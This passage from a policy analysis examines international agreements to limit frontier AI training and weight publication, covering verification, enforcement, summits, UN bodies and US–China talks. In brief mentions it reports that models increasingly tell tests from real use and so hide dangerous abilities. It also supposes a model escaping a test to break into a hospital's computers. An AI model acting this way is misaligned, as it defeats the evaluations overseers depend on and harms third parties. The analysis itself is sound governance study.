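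The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Other powerful countries could join the council later. If the council approved a member's request to inspect a suspicious site, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but its disputed status would make formal membership difficult. The draft therefore suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear materials.

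If a country stayed out, members would first refuse by default to sell it AI chips or the machines to make them. They could then impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. A country that joined could keep its chips and go on running existing models under supervision, which gives governments a positive reason to sign.

The draft also tries to stop countries from joining, buying chips and then leaving. A withdrawing member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it left. Other members could not be sure that it would comply. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

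### Designs from 2026

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* describes a future in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040. In Gan's summary (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both countries declare their compute, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited data centres.

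Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan recommends a deal among all major powers, with a verified slowdown by the United States and China. The plan relies on what AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A government that cheated would risk losing its own data centres.

*Plan A* would make all AI research public, whereas MIRI's draft would restrict some of it. Publication makes secret breakthroughs less likely and lets more companies catch up, but it also helps developers in countries outside the deal. The members would then need tighter control over those countries' chips.

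*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement to limit training compute that the NATO countries and China have signed. A few non-members have much less ability to develop frontier AI, but enough to matter. Finke expects the members to press these countries to sign. If one of these non-members instead obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit, members could withdraw with four months' notice.

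The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far has taken about four months, so the members would have time to resume training and stay ahead. This protects their lead, but a single holdout could end the restraint for everyone. If the danger comes from the models themselves and not from who owns them, the most permissive country would still have decided regulation for everyone.

### The smallest group that would be enough

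An agreement on training would need both the United States and China, which are probably the only countries that can train a frontier model without chips from foreign companies. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would also have to join or cooperate, because they control essential steps in the chip supply chain and could otherwise supply a country outside the agreement.

These five governments could delay everyone else for a limited time. In the earlier example, an embargo on new chips would lengthen a third country's wait for a dangerous model from 11 months to two years. If restrictions on research also slowed improvements in methods, the wait could be three and a half years. Scher and colleagues similarly expect that a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would last only until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

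But Germany might need only about 14 months, because it already has the JUPITER supercomputer. The group of five would therefore have to add the countries that own large clusters, or persuade them to accept inspections, within about a year.

One government is enough to stop a hosted model, because the developer's home country can order the developer to stop serving customers everywhere, as the United States did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. An agreement would still help receiving countries, because it could oblige the home country to act when they report a danger. Without one, Castria can only ask Arden for help. If several countries are home to comparable models, each country must accept the same duty.

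An agreement to restrict the publication of weights needs the most members, because every country able to train a comparable model has to take part. Suppose there are five such countries, and each honestly and independently judges whether a harmful model is safe to publish. With the error rate used earlier, there is a 0.58 probability that at least one wrongly permits publication. If four join an agreement that reliably stops harmful releases, only the fifth can make that mistake, and the probability falls to 0.16.

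That is a large improvement, but the country most likely to stay out is one that would gain from the release. If it values publication at +1, as the self-interested country in the earlier example did, it permits the release with probability 0.84. The agreement then reduces the overall probability of release only from 0.92 to 0.84.

A limit on training avoids this problem for a while, because a model can't be published until someone has trained it. But people also lose the hosted version, which a government could have supervised and withdrawn. The limit also does nothing about weights that are already public. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using published models, and their draft only prohibits training them much further.

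### Could inspectors catch a secret project?

Each of these plans needs a way to check what data centres are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals for international AI agreements commonly depend on tools that don't yet exist in a reliable enough form, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof of how much training a developer has done. Scher and colleagues think the best versions would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be physically present in the data centres.

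The countries enforcing an agreement would first have to know where the data centers are. A site with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think finding one with fewer than 100 would be very difficult. Enforcing their own threshold of 16 chips would therefore depend on sales records, police work and whistleblowers. Interviews with researchers could also help, since they estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

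Inspectors can probably check a limit on frontier training today, but their job will get harder. If training methods keep improving at the rate MIRI's draft assumes, in about two years 1,000 chips will be able to do what takes 10,000 now. A project that intelligence services could find today will then fit in a building they might miss.

Gan models how this kind of pressure affects a pause between two rivals. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so their total compute doubles every six months. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months, leaving the leader much less time to notice and respond.

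Closer monitoring can make up for the shorter warning, but eventually it costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months, while the pause in *Plan A* is supposed to last 60 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the countries have no reason to start one.

The exact dates depend on assumptions about how much each country gains and loses, so they aren't forecasts. The more useful result is that a pause is fragile if the number of chips keeps growing. MIRI's draft would let its council cap yearly AI chip production, which would slow that growth considerably.

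An agreement could not easily replace chip counts with tests of finished models. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests may miss a dangerous ability. A compute limit is a cruder measure of danger, but inspectors can check it without relying on how the model behaves.

### A great power outside the agreement

The methods that worked on Nauru and Bermuda would be much less effective against the United States or China. FATF's 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF did not put the country on either of its lists. The minimum tax has an exception for American multinational groups. The Montreal Protocol had the advantage of American support.

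If the United States stayed out of an AI agreement, an embargo would be nearly hopeless, because American companies design most AI chips and own most of the compute. China depends more on imports. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. The threat might work, but China could restrict its rare earth exports in response. For the threat to work, China would also have to believe that the United States would lift the restrictions once China signed.

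An agreement is hard to enforce against a great power, even one that has signed it. Finke assumes that members could not switch off one another's data centres. If that is right, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

The agreement therefore has to benefit both powers. Gan's model gives some reason to think it could, because in the model a joint pause lowers the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development without changing who is ahead. But racing is also a stable outcome, since neither country wants to stop alone. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), President Trump said in November that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. This is at least a sign that both governments see some common interest.

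### Enforcement by force

MIRI's draft authorises members to sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware if other measures have failed and they have credible evidence that somebody is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one, and that data centres could probably be disabled with little harm to people nearby. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents.

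Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a country outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise. If it had nuclear weapons, an attack on its data centres could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. Whether a strike is worth that risk depends on how dangerous the model is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but a government that put the chance far lower would have little reason to threaten war.

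The draft also brings back the unilateralist's curse. Any member may act on what it considers credible evidence, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The most alarmed member could therefore start a conflict over a data centre that was doing nothing wrong. Requiring approval beforehand would reduce this danger, but it would slow the response and let either the United States or China block action against a friend.

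Trade restrictions carry less risk of war than force does, and they can be reversed. But they are also slower, and a country that already has enough chips for a dangerous training run may finish it before the lack of new ones matters. To avoid relying on force, an agreement therefore has to restrict chips before a holdout has accumulated enough for such a run.

### What if the world agrees on the wrong rule?

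If a treaty had extended the American ban on mitochondrial donation to every country, Britain could not have tested the treatment. A uniform AI rule could similarly last for decades because nobody would be free to show it was unnecessary.

The danger is greatest with a limit on training, because nobody can observe whether a larger model would be safe if nobody may train one. Researchers can still study existing models, and MIRI's draft allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. But evidence from weaker models may not show whether a larger one would be safe, and MIRI would expect a failed experiment with superintelligence to leave no chance to learn from it.

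Control over the rules would also rest with very few people. MIRI's draft would let the United States and China amend the agreement without the other members' consent. Either could block a change, so the world would depend on the more cautious of these two governments instead of the most permissive government anywhere.

Finke studied treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specified criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommends that an AI agreement start with a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions under which development could safely continue. Companies would have an incentive to meet those conditions without reducing the risk, and others might want to keep the limit on development after the danger had passed, so the conditions would have to measure the risk itself.

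The default when members disagree also matters a great deal. Suppose two countries decide independently whether to lift a limit, each with the 16% error rate used before. If the limit stays until both want to lift it, they keep an unnecessary limit 29% of the time and lift a necessary one 3% of the time. If it expires unless both renew it, the two figures are reversed. Permanence is the better default when the feared harm is irreversible, and expiry is better when a mistake would be easy to correct.

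An agreement could set different defaults for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. Trager and colleagues propose only minimum standards, and each country could choose how to meet them. If a country thought the standards for hosted models were too strict, the agreement could let it test a looser rule on a small number of users, as long as it stopped if the results were bad. A country couldn't run such a trial with published weights, so the rule for them would need to be the hardest to relax.

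## Would anything governments have agreed so far bind a permissive country?

No existing international agreement would stop a country from training a dangerous model or publishing its weights if the government saw nothing wrong with doing so. Only one is a treaty, and it doesn't cover most of what frontier developers do before a release. The rest are declarations, voluntary promises and arrangements for talks. The United States and China have both signed a few of these, but only ones that require very little.

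### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has 46 member countries. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. China did not help draft it and has not signed.

The convention binds only countries that ratify it, not those that have only signed. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

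Belmora could ratify the convention and still permit Heron. The treaty is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its duties fall mainly on public authorities. Each country chooses whether to apply the same duties to private companies or to deal with them in some other suitable way. The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

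The convention also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, so it would rarely cover a training run. Publishing the weights would end that exclusion, and Belmora would then have to assess the risks to human rights and reduce them. But a country only has to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. If Belmora's government honestly concluded that Heron was harmless, it could allow the release without breaking the treaty. If it acted in bad faith, it would still face no penalty under the convention, which relies on reports to a conference of the member countries.

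### Four summits

Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three more summits followed, and the two countries that matter most for training have not always signed the same texts:

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
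| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

None of these texts is legally binding. The New Delhi declaration had the widest support, with 86 countries calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. But its measures are voluntary and it sets no limit on what anyone may train or publish, so a government can sign it without changing its plans.

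The strictest promises came from companies. At the Seoul summit, 16 developers promised to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. As written, this covers training, hosting and publishing. The signatories included China's Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, so the commitments had a wider geographic reach than most government texts on safety.

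But each company sets its own limit on tolerable risk and judges whether a model has reached it. The most optimistic company can therefore still go ahead, which is the original form of the unilateralist's curse. Zhipu (Z.ai) published GLM-5.2 despite the model's skill at cyberattacks. It may have considered the risk tolerable, so the release doesn't prove that it broke its pledge. DeepSeek and Moonshot never signed the pledge.

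### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first two meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, and every UN member can take part, including countries not invited to any AI summit. The panel summarises research but does not prescribe policies, and neither body deals with military AI.

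The United States has opposed both the panel and international governance of AI more generally. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

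A good report from the panel could still reduce regulators' honest mistakes by giving them the same evidence. It would have much less influence on a government that expected to profit anyway.

The UN Security Council can issue orders that all member countries must obey, even those that disagree, and it has used this power to make countries change their laws. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered them to criminalise the financing of terrorism. In 2004 it ordered them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups.

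The Council could in principle order every country to forbid publishing certain weights. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto an order, so this would work against Belmora but not against any of those five. So far the Council has only heard about the problem. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed it on 23 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

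### Safety institutes and a Chinese alternative

Several governments have set up institutes that test frontier models. In 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded a network to compare testing methods. China is not a member.

The network can give governments better information, but it cannot stop a release. When the British and American institutes found that K3 would attack computer networks, they could only publish the result.

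Their findings are also persuasive only if other governments trust them. The American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It belongs to the Commerce Department and is meant to be independent, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That gives Chinese officials one more reason to doubt an American warning about a Chinese model.

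At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based there. China's accompanying plan emphasised sharing technology and helping poorer countries use it. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the same conference a year later.

Such an organisation could include many countries that the Western institutes leave out. But countries would join mainly for access to Chinese technology, so the organisation seems unlikely to start by restricting that technology. Without the United States, it also could not limit training at the frontier.

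### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China, the two countries most able to train a frontier model, have talked directly about AI, though not often. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is one of the few limits on AI that both governments have accepted, but it covers only one use and doesn't restrict training or publishing a model.

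Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington.

After the visit, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh result on the list is an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue's next meeting is in November.

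Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced the incident line before the leaders met. The governments also use different terms for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI".

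Trump made the limits of the deal clear on the day Xi got home, when he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*. He estimated that the United States was one to two years ahead and did not want to open American AI up to China.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat fuller plan. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries would use the dialogue, due in Shenzhen, to share testing methods and set up direct alerts about serious incidents. Bessent also expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems, which would be closer to what a real agreement would cover. The Chinese list had not included them.

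As the November meeting approached, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public rules on who would staff the alert channel, what counted as an incident or what a government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

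A working channel could prevent that kind of mistake. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered it. But the channel would be used only after the model had been trained, and each government would remain free to permit the next model. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November do not by themselves commit either country to anything.

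Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

Pressure for something stronger grew quickly in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. The EU called for global rules the same week, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). Global rules need both China and the United States.

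Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, promised to put AI at the centre of the country's G20 presidency in 2027 and then develop a "new global code". The G20 includes the United States, China and several countries that could come next, such as Germany and Saudi Arabia, but not the Emirates, the Netherlands or Taiwan. Its declarations are not legally binding, so a code agreed there would also need national laws.

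Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that no country, including Britain, has a law specifically on superintelligence. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that copyright law had already effectively banned superintelligence in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer, replied that this was an overstatement, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but usually commits no crime.

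Company leaders proposed limits that could start without a treaty. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for frontier developers in democracies to slow down or pause together, including a pause before a model helps build its successor. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said he favoured a coordinated slowdown. Kahn (2026) notes in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that the companies might need an exemption from antitrust law, because competitors are normally barred from agreeing to hold back a product.

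The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further and proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

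A pause among American companies can work without China if it is shorter than their lead over Chinese developers. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and keep working at the same speed. After a four-month American pause they would be two months behind, and after an eight-month pause they would be two months ahead. Catching up might take them longer in practice, but if their lag is closer to the three months that Raschka calculated for open-weight models, the pause would have to be very short.

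Altman and Brockman's limits would cause the same problem at each limit. If proving the safeguards good enough took four months at the first limit, the second could use up the rest of a six-month lead. The proposal would then work only if Chinese developers accepted the limits and outsiders had some way to check scores that each company measures on its own computers. Amodei himself warned in September that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, ABC News reports.

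None of the company proposals would have stopped the release of K3. They could delay when a dangerous ability first appears, and therefore when it reaches open-weight models that learn from the leaders. But they give nobody authority over a developer that has not agreed to them.

### The White House's response

When asked about human extinction on 10 September, Trump said he had no concerns about it but worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI". On 29 September, he announced that he and a group of company leaders had signed an accord. The accord provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

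The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says its signatories include the leaders of six large American companies. The White House therefore accepted that frontier models need some outside review, but left it to the companies instead of making it a condition of training or release. The accord could improve American practice without China, but it does not constrain Chinese companies or an American company that stops complying.

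Trump rejected safety work with China only days after agreeing to the dialogue. The two positions are compatible if the dialogue is only for talking, which is all the published results require.

### How long might a treaty take?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, at the UN in Geneva for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

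The Geneva talks work by consensus, so every government has a veto. The country that wants the fewest rules can therefore stop all the others from adopting any in that forum. This is a second way the most permissive country can decide the outcome, by blocking the agreement meant to restrain it.

At that pace, an AI treaty would arrive much too late. Even without the 13 years of discussion, the two years of drafting could use up most or all of the time a third country needs to match a dangerous American or Chinese model.

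Agreements on weapons may be unusually slow to reach, because the armed forces that would have to give up the weapons have a lot of influence over their governments' positions. Governments moved much faster on ozone, agreeing the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only two years after the first general convention. But industry could replace CFCs, whereas nobody has a substitute for the most capable AI model. Armed forces are also interested in frontier AI.

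### What governments have done quickly

Testing has been the fastest form of cooperation. The British and American institutes published their assessment of K3 a week after its launch. They needed neither a treaty nor permission from Beijing, because K3 was already available as a hosted model.

Trump and Xi also moved fairly quickly on the incident channel. They agreed in May to start talks and in September to create it, although agreeing to have a channel is easier than deciding what to report through it.

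The two could be useful together. With a working channel, Washington could have sent Beijing the detailed results on K3 before Moonshot published the weights, and asked for a delay. Beijing would have had no obligation to agree, but it might have wanted to if the tests had shown a danger to Chinese hospitals as well as foreign ones.
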